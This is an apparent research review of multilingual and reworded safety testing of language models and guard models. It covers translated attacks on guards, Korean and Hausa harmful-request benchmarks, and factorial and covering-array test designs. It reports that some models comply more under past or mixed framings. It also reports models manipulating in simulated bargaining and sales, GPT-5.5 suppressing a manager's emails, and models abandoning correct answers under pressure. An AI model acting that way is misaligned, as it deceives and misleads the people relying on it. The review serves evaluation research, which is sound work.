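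The English results are much less useful for predicting the size of translation's effect. Among guards that clearly reacted to English rewording, translation changed between 1.5 and 4.4 times as many verdicts as rewording did. Nemotron Nano 9B and Claude Sonnet 5 look equally stable in English, at 0.5 and 0.6 points. Nemotron Nano caught only 54% of the attacks in English, and it missed an additional 3.1% to 4.5% of the attacks in German, French and Turkish. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 98.8% in English and showed no significant change in any of those languages. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano missed an additional 7.4%, but the researchers didn't test Claude there.

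The number of changed verdicts also doesn't show whether a guard got better or worse. ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts, yet the share of harmless actions it blocked fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in the other languages, and it caught about as many attacks. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, that share rose by 5 points in Amharic. A few instructions account for much of the effect. On one, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps before translation into Turkish and 92% after. The benchmark has only 58 instructions, so another set could give noticeably different averages, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

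Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable because it could judge the actions on this benchmark without the user's instruction. It gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers removed the instruction entirely. Its score of zero is reassuring for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a translated instruction that it needed to read. Gemini 3.8 Flash also produced the translations, although that hardly matters if the instructions don't affect its verdicts.

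### Guards that judge reworded responses

Guards looked much less stable under English paraphrase in an earlier study, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025). It tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which judge whether a language model's response is safe. The study paraphrased each response and checked whether the guard's label changed. Between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently labelled unsafe got the opposite label in at least one paraphrase, compared with fewer than 1% of those it had confidently labelled safe.

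Two differences between the studies help explain why the first range is so far above 1.4 points. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, whereas the later study reworded an instruction and left the action unchanged. They also counted a response if any of its paraphrases changed the label, while the later figures are averages. Even if each paraphrase independently had only a 1.4% chance of changing the label, at least one of ten would change it for about 13% of responses.

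Some of the changed labels may also have been correct, because some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked them for this. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough according to human ratings, though a stricter setting improved this. The group of confidently unsafe responses seems to have been small. For one guard the rate is 35.71%, which would fit 5 out of 14 responses or 10 out of 28.

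The study's second comparison between axes is less reassuring. The researchers rewrote responses in four unusual styles, including legal language and pirate talk. Among confidently safe responses, the share with a changed label rose from below 1% under ordinary paraphrase to between 6% and 49% under the new styles, depending on the guard. Granite Guardian 8B was the most stable of the six guards under ordinary paraphrase, at 0.06%, but the second least stable under the new styles, at 18.9%. The rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.26, but that figure is very imprecise with six guards, and the rates under ordinary paraphrase were all so low that small differences between them may be chance. Still, those low rates gave no reason to expect that a change of style could alter so many labels.

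Pinneri and Louizos claim that the gains from training on paraphrases carry over to unseen styles, but this holds for only part of their results. They trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, which cut label changes under ordinary paraphrase by 45% to 81%. With the new styles, all six guards became more stable on confidently unsafe responses. On confidently safe ones, three improved and three got worse, including Granite Guardian 8B, whose rate of label changes rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Training also changes which responses a guard is confident about, so these groups aren't identical before and after.

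## Safety tests that vary language, framing or wording together

Zhou and colleagues tested paraphrase, translation and reframing only separately. Testing them together requires a *factorial design*, an experiment that tests every combination of the chosen values of its variables. Few studies of safety behaviour use one, and their results are mixed. In the largest, the combined effect of language and setting is roughly the sum of their separate effects for most models. For other combinations, the combined effect is so different from the separate effects that changing one variable at a time would predict the wrong direction of change.

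### Korean wording and Korean settings

Someone in Seoul who asks a chatbot for something harmful will probably write in Korean and mention Korean places and agencies. Translating an American safety benchmark changes only the language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied the language and the setting independently.

The study used 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military or infrastructure information. The 565 requests with no local references have two versions, one in English and one in Korean. The other 670 have four, because the team also replaced American institutions, people and places with comparable Korean ones. Native Korean speakers did this work by hand. The 14 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four models from Korean companies.

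Each request has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content a response might contain. Three judge models answer them by majority vote. The harm score is the percentage of "yes" answers, with more weight on the most dangerous content, and refusals score 0.

Korean wording lowered the average harm score by 10.2 points on requests without local references, and Korean settings lowered it by 4.5 points on requests with local references. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which switching the language changed whether a model complied. In about a third of them, the change went against the average, with the model refusing in English but complying in Korean.

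The interaction is the effect of Korean wording in an American setting minus its effect in a Korean setting. It is zero if the effects of wording and setting add. It was +7.7 points for K-EXAONE and +7.0 for Kanana 2, both Korean models, and these were the only values that stayed significant after correction for 14 tests. It was +5.6 for Llama 4 Maverick and between −3.4 and +3.2 for the other 11 models.

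A positive value here means that the two safety gains overlap. When both the wording and the setting are Korean, adding K-EXAONE's separately measured gains gives a harm score almost 8 points lower than the actual score. That condition is also the closest to how most of its users would write. For 11 of the 14 models, the same calculation would be within about 3 points of the actual score.

Lee and colleagues suggest that Korean wording and Korean names may signal the same thing, so the second adds little to the first. They note that the other two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, show no such overlap, so Korean training alone can't explain it.

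Part of the interaction may come from measuring it in points rather than proportions. If Korean wording always cut a harm score by 40% and a Korean setting always cut it by 30%, a model that started at 50 would score 21 with both changes. Adding the two separate drops would predict a score of 15, so the interaction would be +6 points.

Errors by the judges could also produce an interaction, because a scoring error in any one of the four versions changes the result. People labelled responses to 97 of the tasks, and the panel's scores matched theirs least well for Korean translations that kept the original setting, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the other versions. But an error common to all models would have shifted all 14 interactions, and most are close to zero.

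### Plain requests and elaborate prompts

The prompts in the main test are elaborate, and many use role-play, disguised text or emotional appeals. Lee and colleagues also reduced every request to one or two plain sentences, made the same Korean versions of these, and counted how often each model complied. Average compliance was 9.6%.

For closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the effect of Korean wording hardly depended on the kind of prompt. It lowered their average harm score by 4.0 points with elaborate prompts and their compliance by 4.5 points with plain ones. For open models, the direction of the effect depended on the prompt. Korean lowered their harm score by 13.7 points with elaborate prompts, but raised the compliance of the five general-purpose open models by 6.0 points with plain ones. Testing these models in Korean with only one kind of prompt would therefore give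 a misleading picture of how the language affects their safety.

The harm score and the compliance rate are different measures, so the exact sizes aren't comparable. But the reversal doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure, because open models also refused elaborate prompts more often in Korean than in English.

A likely reason is that red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave in order to test it) refined the elaborate prompts through repeated attempts against mostly American models. Translation can spoil the pacing, phrasing or cultural detail that made a prompt work. Prompts selected because they succeed in English will therefore tend to do worse in any other language, even if the model is no safer in that language. The plain requests were not tuned this way. Much of the apparent safety of open models in Korean may therefore come from how the prompts were selected, and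 the same bias could affect any study that starts from prompts known to work in one condition.

Refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, roughly doubling for some models. More frequent refusals do not fully explain the lower harm scores, because 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean when they did not refuse.

### English and Hausa with four framings

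Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested every combination of language and framing on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests on themes relevant to Nigeria, such as local kinds of fraud, and native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. They framed each request in four ways, setting it in the present, the past, the future and a mixture of periods. This produced 480 prompts and 1,440 responses across the three models, with 60 responses per model for each combination of language and framing.

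Claude was safer in Hausa than in English. The paper's abstract gives 45.0% safe responses in Hausa and 36.7% in English, while its tables give 44.6% and 37.1%, which match the results for the separate framings. GPT-5.1 was safer in English (45.4%) than in Hausa (30.8%), and Gemini was about equally unsafe in both. Overall, framing had a larger effect than language. Across models and languages, 40.0% of responses were safe with the present framing, 15.6% with the past, 57.2% with the future and 28.1% with the mixture.

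Said and Sani describe Claude as significantly safer in Hausa but report no significance test. If Claude's 480 responses were all independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 7.5 points or more about 9% of the time. Human experts also checked 270 responses and found that the judge model had missed harmful content in 26. If it missed more in Hausa than in English, that could account for part of the gap.

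Their own results mostly don't support their further conclusion that language and framing often do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The baseline is the present framing in English, where GPT-5.1 responded unsafely to 38.3% of requests, Gemini to 73.3% and Claude to 60.0%. Changing only the language to Hausa changes these rates to 70.0%, 66.7% and 51.7%. The table shows what happens when the framing changes too.

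| Model | Framing | Unsafe in English | Predicted in Hausa, points add | Measured in Hausa | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Past | 83.3% | 115.0% | 85.0% | −30.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Future | 36.7% | 68.3% | 43.3% | −25.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Mixture | 60.0% | 91.7% | 78.3% | −13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Past | 91.7% | 85.0% | 83.3% | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Future | 58.3% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0.0 |
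| Gemini 3 Pro | Mixture | 75.0% | 68.3% | 86.7% | +18.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Past | 85.0% | 76.7% | 78.3% | +1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Future | 43.3% | 35.0% | 23.3% | −11.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Mixture | 63.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% | +13.3 |

Only three of the nine combinations did more harm than the sum of the separate effects, and one of those exceeded the sum by less than 2 points. The standard error of each interaction is 10 to 13 points if responses are independent, so the two larger excesses could easily be due to chance. Both involve the mixture of periods, the most complicated framing, so it might be worth testing those two combinations again with more requests.

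The effect of the past framing differed substantially between languages only for GPT-5.1, where it raised unsafe responses by 45 points in English and 15 in Hausa. The increases were 18 and 17 points for Gemini, and 25 and 27 for Claude. For Gemini and Claude, separate tests of Hausa and the past framing would therefore have predicted their combined effect to within 2 points.

GPT-5.1's interaction of −30 points is the strongest in the table. Chance would produce one that large about 0.6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction for nine comparisons. The combination does less harm than the sum of the two separate effects, which runs against the paper's conclusion. Saturation explains much of this, because the past framing already draws unsafe answers to 83% of requests in English, so Hausa can't add another 32 points. Adding log-odds, which allows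 for saturation, predicts 95% unsafe answers. The measured rate was 85%, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

The paper's most extreme examples aren't evidence of an interaction either. Gemini's lowest safety rate, 8.3%, comes from the past framing in English, which is a single change from the baseline. The ratio of 9.2 between the best and worst conditions compares Claude with Gemini. The largest ratio within one model is 5.8.

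Every condition uses the same requests, so matching the responses request by request would give a more precise test, but the published counts don't allow this because they are inconsistent. GPT-5.1 gave 109 safe responses in English and 74 in Hausa, so at least 35 must have gone from safe to unsafe, but Said and Sani count only 18. They released the prompts and code but withheld the responses to avoid publishing harmful instructions. Anyone who wants to check would have to run the experiment again, preferably several times, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary.

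### Framing measured in three wordings

A test has to put each framing into particular words, and different wording might change the result. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, checked this for part of a large factorial study of six models. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or arranging information in ways that undermine someone's ability to make an informed decision.

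The study has six simulated environments. In one, two models divide 100 tokens according to how highly each claims to value them, and manipulation means overstating that value by more than 10%. In another, the model sells a product and answers five questions from a buyer, and the measure is the share of misleading or false answers. Zaman and colleagues varied three axes in every environment:

- The framing has five levels, from an instruction to be honest to explicit permission to manipulate.
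- The incentive has three levels, from none to high.
- The difficulty has three levels, which determine how much the model would gain from manipulating.

This makes 45 combinations per model in each environment. Each combination has 20 runs in bargaining, 5 in sales and various numbers in the other environments, for a total of 13,590 scenarios.

Zaman and colleagues use a slope to measure how steeply manipulation changes across the levels of each axis. In bargaining, the average slope (ignoring its sign) was 0.250 for incentives, 0.112 for framing and 0.034 for difficulty. In sales, it was 0.087 for difficulty, 0.026 for framing and 0.010 for incentives. A test that varied only the framing would have missed the axis with the largest slope in both settings.

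To test whether the framing slopes depended on wording, the team wrote two new versions of every framing, one formal and one conversational. They checked that neither added a hint of reward or penalty, because the incentive axis covers those.

| Environment | Original and two new wordings | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.095, 0.092, 0.078 | 1.21 |
| Sales | 0.034, 0.031, 0.029 | 1.19 |

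The models also kept their ranking under every wording. In this case, a result measured with one wording held for the others. Zaman and colleagues had set a lenient criterion in advance, which allowed the largest slope to be four times the smallest, but the slopes differed by much less than that.

The check covered only two of the six environments, with one combination of incentive and difficulty in each, so it doesn't show whether wording would matter more under a strong incentive. The rankings were also stable only within an environment. Between the first five environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055, so a model's manipulation ranking in one barely predicted its ranking in another. Each of these correlations is imprecise because it uses only six models.

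Although the design crosses all three axes, the main analysis averages over two of them to measure the third, which hides any interaction. One may appear in the email environment, where the model sorts a manager's messages under instructions hinting that the company would like certain topics to disappear. GPT-5.5 suppressed such messages to a noticeable extent only when the framing encouraged it to hide them and the incentive was moderate. Varying either axis alone from a neutral default would have shown almost no effect. But this result comes from 12 runs, and the effect vanished under a high incentive, so it may be noise.

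### A case where the wording mattered

*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) found much larger differences between wordings. It measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, not whether they comply with harmful requests. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a correct answer, a follow-up message in English named a wrong option. The message either presented that option as a possible answer or asserted that it was correct, and either did or didn't ask the model to check independently. The researchers tested each of the four combinations in three wordings, on 1,415 correct answers to 100 underlying questions.

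The table shows effects on how often models chose the wrong option, in percentage points.

| Wording | Asserting instead of suggesting | Asking the model to check | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | +42.5 | −13.8 | +19.9 |
| Full sentence | +28.5 | −11.5 | +16.5 |
| Instruction to consider the option | +20.1 | −27.0 | +22.7 |

The effect of assertion was twice as large in one wording as in another. One reason may be that the wordings aren't close paraphrases. The assertive version of the third wording is an instruction to treat the option as correct, while the other two are statements that it is correct. Paraphrasing a message in Twi had a larger effect, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2% on the same 48 cases.

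The interaction varied much less, from 16.5 to 22.7 points, and is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on such instructions. When the message only suggested the wrong option, asking the model to check cut the share of wrong choices from 54.1% to 26.8%. When the message asserted that the wrong option was correct, the same request cut the share only from 74.7% to 67.0%. Adding the separate effects of the two changes, in either percentage points or log-odds, would have predicted about 47% for the combination.

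Some tests need to measure the interaction itself. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) crosses the type of treatment (evidence-based or alternative) with the tone of the question (positive or negative) and the format of the conversation (one turn or several). The risky questions are those that are positive about an alternative treatment or negative about an evidence-based one, so neither treatment type nor tone alone makes a question risky. Averaging over the treatments to find the effect of tone would mix the risky questions with the safe ones.

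### Separating a language's general effect from its effect on one request

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, it may be less safe in Swahili in general, or it may be much less safe on a few requests and unaffected on the rest. The difference matters when perturbations are combined, because a general effect measured on one set of requests should carry over to another, but an effect specific to certain requests won't.

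Zhang and colleagues separated the two with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Here the students are the 61 model configurations, the questions are 315 harmful requests in each language, and a correct answer is a safe response. The model is

log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)].

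In the first bracket, θ is the AI model's general safety and δ is its particular strength or weakness in the language. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty the language adds to every request, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For example, a request might have α = 1 and β = 0.5, and an AI model might have θ = 2 and δ = 0. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the log-odds are 1.5 and the chance of a safe response is 82%. If another language has γ = 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If this request also has τ = 1.0 in that language, the chance falls to 55%. In perturbation terms, τ is an interaction between the request and the language.

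Because the terms add in log-odds, the same γ of 0.3 lowers the chance of a safe response by 5 percentage points if it starts at 82%, but by only 0.3 points if it starts at 99%. A tester who compared percentage points might conclude that the language did not affect the second request.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 0.2 and lowering τ by 0.2 for every request in that language leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages as anchors, and required their τ to be close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are near zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. The general effect of a language, γ, is then roughly its effect on the anchors.

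The 100 most extreme combinations of request and language change considerably when English is no longer the reference language. On average, two lists made with different reference languages share about 55 of their 100 entries. That is far more than the 3 or 4 expected by chance, but too few to treat any single entry as certain.

Request-specific effects were most common in the languages with the least training data. After allowing for the general effect, 44% of the non-anchor requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were still harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons were especially likely to have high values for the request-specific effect. Some high values came from mistakes in the test, such as a phrase for starting a car without its key that was translated as "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases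 with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

Including τ noticeably improved predictions. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data and measured how often the method predicted a higher chance of safety for a safe response than for an unsafe one. It did so 94% of the time with τ and 89% without it. When they hid a whole language, the figure was still 87.5%, although the method had no request-specific information about that language.

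When a whole family of AI models was hidden, a simpler method did slightly better, with 86% compared with 83%. This method looks up how often other models responded safely to the same request in the same language. Models from different developers therefore share some dangerous combinations of request and language, so testers have a reason to retest known combinations on every new model.

These estimates are based on about 1.9 million responses, ten for each combination of request, language and configuration. In a simulation where one underlying trait determined safety, the main pattern accounted for 24% of the variation with one response per combination and 73% with ten. An experiment such as Said and Sani's, with 60 requests and one response per condition, can't reliably separate a general effect of Hausa from its effect on particular requests.

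The choice of requests can affect a test's results more than the choice of models. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models gave in to users' mistaken medical beliefs. In multi-turn conversations, the odds of a model giving in were about 16 times as high for a question that tended to draw such responses as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a model prone to giving them as for an average model. An interaction measured on a small set of requests may therefore reflect those requests more than the axes being varied.

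### Paraphrase, translation and reframing on one request

Apart from work mainly intended to attack models, no published safety test seems to have applied a paraphrase, a translation and a reframing together to the same harmful request. Lee and colleagues came closest by comparing plain and elaborate prompts in English and Korean, which changed both framing and language. Removing the elaborate framing also shortened and reworded each request, so the comparison can't separate the effect of framing from that of wording.

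Another recent experiment, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), divides 190 harmful requests into parts and translates the parts separately into Spanish or Chinese. After correction for the study's 46 tests, only one interaction remained significant, for DeepSeek in Spanish. None of the comparisons of which part was translated remained significant.

A full test of three changes needs eight versions of each request: the original, three with one change, three with two changes and one with all three. If p₁₁₁ is the unsafe-compliance rate with all three changes, p₁₁₀ the rate with only the first two, and so on, the three-way interaction is

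p₁₁₁ − p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ + p₁₀₀ + p₀₁₀ + p₀₀₁ − p₀₀₀.

The three-way interaction is zero if the results for the three single changes and the three pairs fully predict the result for all three changes combined. None of the studies above rules out a large interaction, because two changes whose effects simply add can still interact once a third is present. The open models tested by Lee and colleagues show how this could happen, since the effect of Korean on them depended on the kind of prompt.

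Such a test would also have to check that each change is still present after the next is applied. Zhou and colleagues paraphrased requests by machine-translating them into another language and back, and they used the same translation tools for their Chinese versions. Translating one of those paraphrases into Chinese could give almost the same text as translating the original, leaving only two changes instead of three. Each change also makes some requests lose their original intent. If the losses that Zhou and colleagues' judge estimated for the three changes were independent, only about 71% of requests with all three would still ask for the same harmful thing.

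## How to test combinations at an affordable cost

Testing every combination of three axes takes eight versions of each request if each axis has a single alternative to the default. Five axes with four levels each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Few teams will run that many, so most have to choose which combinations to run and how many requests to use in each.

### What a current safety report varies

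Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its September report on how it tested the model, describes single-turn tests, which send one message and grade the reply. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Anthropic ran them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and again on its chat site, claude.ai, which has one. Anthropic used only English in an abridged evaluation of Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025.

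The tests cover each language with and without a system prompt, but the card gives only one overall rate for each setting, combining all the languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless. If every language had the same number of prompts, that rate could reflect about 95% in all seven languages, or 99.5% in six and 66% in the seventh. Publishing a separate rate for each language would require no further runs.

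Even the two published settings show why crossing is useful. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than Claude Opus 5 (5.3% compared with 3.7%), but on claude.ai it gave them less often (0.5% compared with 1.5%). The two models may have different system prompts on claude.ai, which could explain the reversal, but testing in only one setting would not have revealed it.

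Anthropic tests longer conversations separately from single messages. In tests on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations. The two tests use different prompts and grading rules, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

According to the card, reviewers found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the request looked like an academic or historical exercise. The section on harmful requests gives no rate for this, so readers can't tell whether framing has a larger effect in Hindi than in English. The section also doesn't mention testing paraphrases or typing errors.

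Research tools also mostly change one thing at a time. The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, from Meta, draws on more than 1,800 runs, but it tested pairs of changes only on Qwen3-8B and only on MMLU. The large losses it found there are hard to interpret because some questions may have lost information needed to answer them. For single changes, a judge model and three experts found that 99.8% of the questions they checked kept all of that information. A similar check on the pairs would show how much of the loss came from damaged questions.

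Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that offers 68 kinds of text change and applies exactly one per call. Tran's reason is that studies now write their own versions of each change, so "typos" in one paper may not be the same edit as "typos" in another. That is a good reason to build each change separately, but users can still test combinations by feeding the output of one call into the next. For changes that follow fixed rules, the combined result is just as reproducible as a single change. Users have to record the order, since it can change the result.

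### Sixteen conditions, chosen in two ways

Suppose a team wants to vary language, wording, framing, typing errors and layout. Each of these five axes has a default (level 0) and three alternatives. Testing one change at a time takes 16 conditions, one with every axis at its default and one for each of the 15 alternatives.

We can judge these 16 conditions by counting the pairs of levels they contain. There are ten pairs of axes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, for a total of 160. One-at-a-time testing covers 7 of the 16 for each pair of axes, or 70 in total. The 90 missing pairs are exactly those in which both axes differ from the default, so the design tests no combinations of changes.

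A covering array can include all 160 pairs in the same number of conditions. In the table below, each row is a level of language and each column is a level of wording. The three digits in each cell are the levels of framing, typing errors and layout.

| | Wording 0 | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | 000 | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| Language 1 | 111 | 032 | 320 | 203 |
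| Language 2 | 222 | 301 | 013 | 130 |
| Language 3 | 333 | 210 | 102 | 021 |

Each condition contains ten pairs of values, one for each pair of axes. No pair repeats, so the 16 conditions cover 160 different pairs.

The drawback is that the results are hard to interpret. Sixteen failure rates are just enough to estimate one baseline and the 15 separate effects, so any interactions get mixed into those effects. Suppose language 1 is Korean and framing 2 sets the request in the past. Every condition has a failure rate of 10%, except that Korean and the past framing together raise it to 30%. Only one condition has that pair, the one marked 203 in the Korean row. Each level appears in four conditions, so the average for Korean rises from 10% to 15%. The averages for the past framing, wording 3, layout 3 and the default typing level also rise to 15%, because they are all in that same condition.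 The tester can tell that something in the condition is harmful, but not which level or combination of levels is responsible.

This array also has no mild conditions, since every condition except the default combines exactly four changes. That makes it good at exposing models that can handle one change but not several, though four changes together are also much more likely to alter what the request means.

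Running both designs takes 31 conditions, because they share the default. The single-change results give a prediction for each stack, on the team's chosen scale, and the array provides 15 stacks to check these predictions against. In the example, the tester would see that Korean and the past framing are each harmless alone but that one stack fails three times as often as predicted. That stack has four changes, which form six pairs. Testing all six would identify the pair responsible and bring the total to 37 conditions.

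| Design | Conditions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 16 | The effect of each change on otherwise default inputs |
| Covering array for pairs | 16 | Whether some stacks fail much more than others |
| Both | 31 | Whether single changes predict heavy stacks |
| Covering array for triples | 64 | The same for every set of three levels |
| Default, all single changes, all pairs of changes | 106 | Every two-way interaction, measured from the default |
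| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every interaction |

The design with 106 conditions seems the best choice for a team that needs to know which changes interact. It has about a tenth as many conditions as the full factorial, and no input has more than two changes. However, it can't detect harm that appears only with three or more changes.

### The argument from geometry

Engineers and climate scientists face the same problem when they measure how much a computer model's output depends on its uncertain inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the argument with a cube.

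Three inputs that each range from 0 to 1 form a cube, with the default at the centre. Moving one input to its limit reaches the middle of a face, but never a corner, where all three inputs are at their limits. All the points a tester can reach this way lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube. The sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions, about 16% in five, the number of axes above, and only 0.25% in ten. These percentages overstate how much the method covers, because the points lie on a cross inside the sphere.

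The argument shows that one-at-a-time testing stays away from the corners, where many inputs are extreme at once, but not that anything goes wrong there. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proven to be linear, where the separate effects add up and so predict the results at the corners. Volume is also a poor measure of how much a region matters. If most users' messages have one or two small changes, most of the messages lie near the centre. And there is no halfway point between English and Hausa, so for many text axes it makes more sense to count combinations. By that count, the covering array tests 16 of 1,024 combinations, the same 1.6% as one-at-a-time testing, but has the advantage of spreading them out.

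### Whether the evidence from software carries over

The best evidence for covering arrays comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in the 109 reports on recalled medical devices that had enough detail to tell. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures. None of the failures they counted this way needed more than six conditions.

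If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n settings is almost as good as testing everything. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests, and covering every set of four values would take roughly 20,000 tests.

This evidence could miss a fault that needs eight conditions, because such a fault would rarely show up in use and might go unreported. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST, partly addresses this weakness. It describes several later studies in which tests covering all sets of four to six values detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. NIST still warns that such tests aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

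A few conditions are enough to trigger a failure when the faulty code runs after only a few checks. In an example from NASA (2012), a device fails when its altitude adjustment is 0 and its flow volume is below 2.2 litres per minute. The program checks the altitude, then the volume, and runs the faulty line only if both conditions hold. A single test that meets both conditions reaches that line and fails.

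A neural network has no such line for "Korean with typing errors". Each change shifts thousands of internal numbers slightly, and the output changes when the combined shift is large enough. In the margin model, an item with a margin of 35 points is still answered correctly after any three changes that each reduce the margin by 10 points, but not after any four. There is no reason a failure should require at most two changes, or at most six. Mason and colleagues' image networks did far better than chance on pairs of corruptions but rarely on five or six, although some of those images may have been unrecognisable.

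Language model failures also have to be measured as rates, so each condition needs hundreds of requests. One test can show that a program crashes when altitude is 0 and volume is low, but testing a model on one Korean request with typing errors reveals very little about how it handles other requests in that style.

Kuhn and colleagues say that other classes of software need their own studies, and the equivalent study for neural networks would be simple. A team could run all 1,024 combinations on a small open model with 200 questions, about 205,000 short answers, and record the smallest number of changes that makes the model fail each question. If nearly all the failures needed no more than two changes, the 106-condition design would be enough for that model and those axes. Until someone does this, a covering array is a sensible way to spread out tests of a language model, but it doesn't justify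 claiming that the untested combinations are safe.

### How many requests each condition needs

Interactions need much larger samples than simple differences. Suppose the failure rate is around 10% in every condition and each condition uses different requests. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. The number of requests per condition is

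n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × k × 0.10 × 0.90 / d²,

where k is the number of failure rates in the comparison. A simple difference compares two rates, so detecting 5 points (d = 0.05) takes about 565 requests in each condition, or 1,130 in total. An interaction combines four rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting 5 points then takes about 1,130 requests in each of four conditions, or 4,520 in total. An interaction of 2.5 points would take about 18,000.

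Using the same requests in every condition reduces these numbers a lot. Some requests are more likely than others to get an unsafe answer, whatever form they take. If each condition uses different requests, one condition may get more of these by chance. Sharing requests cancels out this difference when the tester subtracts one rate from another.

We can estimate the saving from Zhou and colleagues' data. If two forms of a request each drew unsafe responses 10% of the time, and these failures were unrelated, 18% of requests would get a safe response in one form and an unsafe response in the other. In a typical comparison between the original and a reworded form, only about 7% did. At 7%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 220 requests instead of 565. If all four conditions are related to the same degree, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 440 requests, or 1,760 responses instead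 of 4,520.

The analysis also has to use the pairing. The tester scores each failure as 1 and each success as 0, then calculates each request's interaction from its four scores. The average of these values is the overall interaction, and their spread gives its standard error. Comparing the four overall rates as if they came from different requests would lose the precision gained by pairing.

Pairing also reveals changes that don't show up in the averages. Tran gives an example from a study still in progress, where swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", hardly changed any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers. Pairing also identifies the requests that pass under each perturbation alone but fail when the two are combined.

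Repeating a request doesn't replace adding new ones, because an interaction can depend on which requests the team happened to choose.

A covering array uses its sample more efficiently than one-at-a-time testing. With 100 requests in each of 16 conditions, one-at-a-time testing measures the effect of Korean by comparing 100 Korean requests with 100 default ones. In the array, four conditions are in Korean and four in English, so 400 requests are compared with 400, and the standard error is half as large. But the result is an average over inputs that combine many perturbations, and it equals the effect of Korean on an otherwise unperturbed request only if Korean doesn't interact with the other axes.

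Large designs also produce false alarms. The 106-condition design yields 90 interactions, and at the 5% level four or five of them will look significant even if none is real. Correcting for 90 tests more than doubles the number of requests needed. Using the first round as a screen and retesting only the largest interactions, with new requests, requires fewer in total.

### Searching for the worst combination

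A team that only wants to know how badly a model can fail can use early results to choose what to test next, instead of measuring every interaction. The simplest method is to test all 15 single changes, keep the most harmful one, and test it with each of the 12 changes on the other four axes. The team then keeps the worst pair and continues adding changes in the same way until all five axes have changed. This takes 46 conditions, including the default.

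This search can miss two changes that are harmful only together, because neither looks worth keeping after the first round. GPT-5.5 hiding messages in Zaman and colleagues' email environment may be an example. Starting the search from the worst few conditions of a covering array would reduce this risk, because the array includes every pair of changes at least once.

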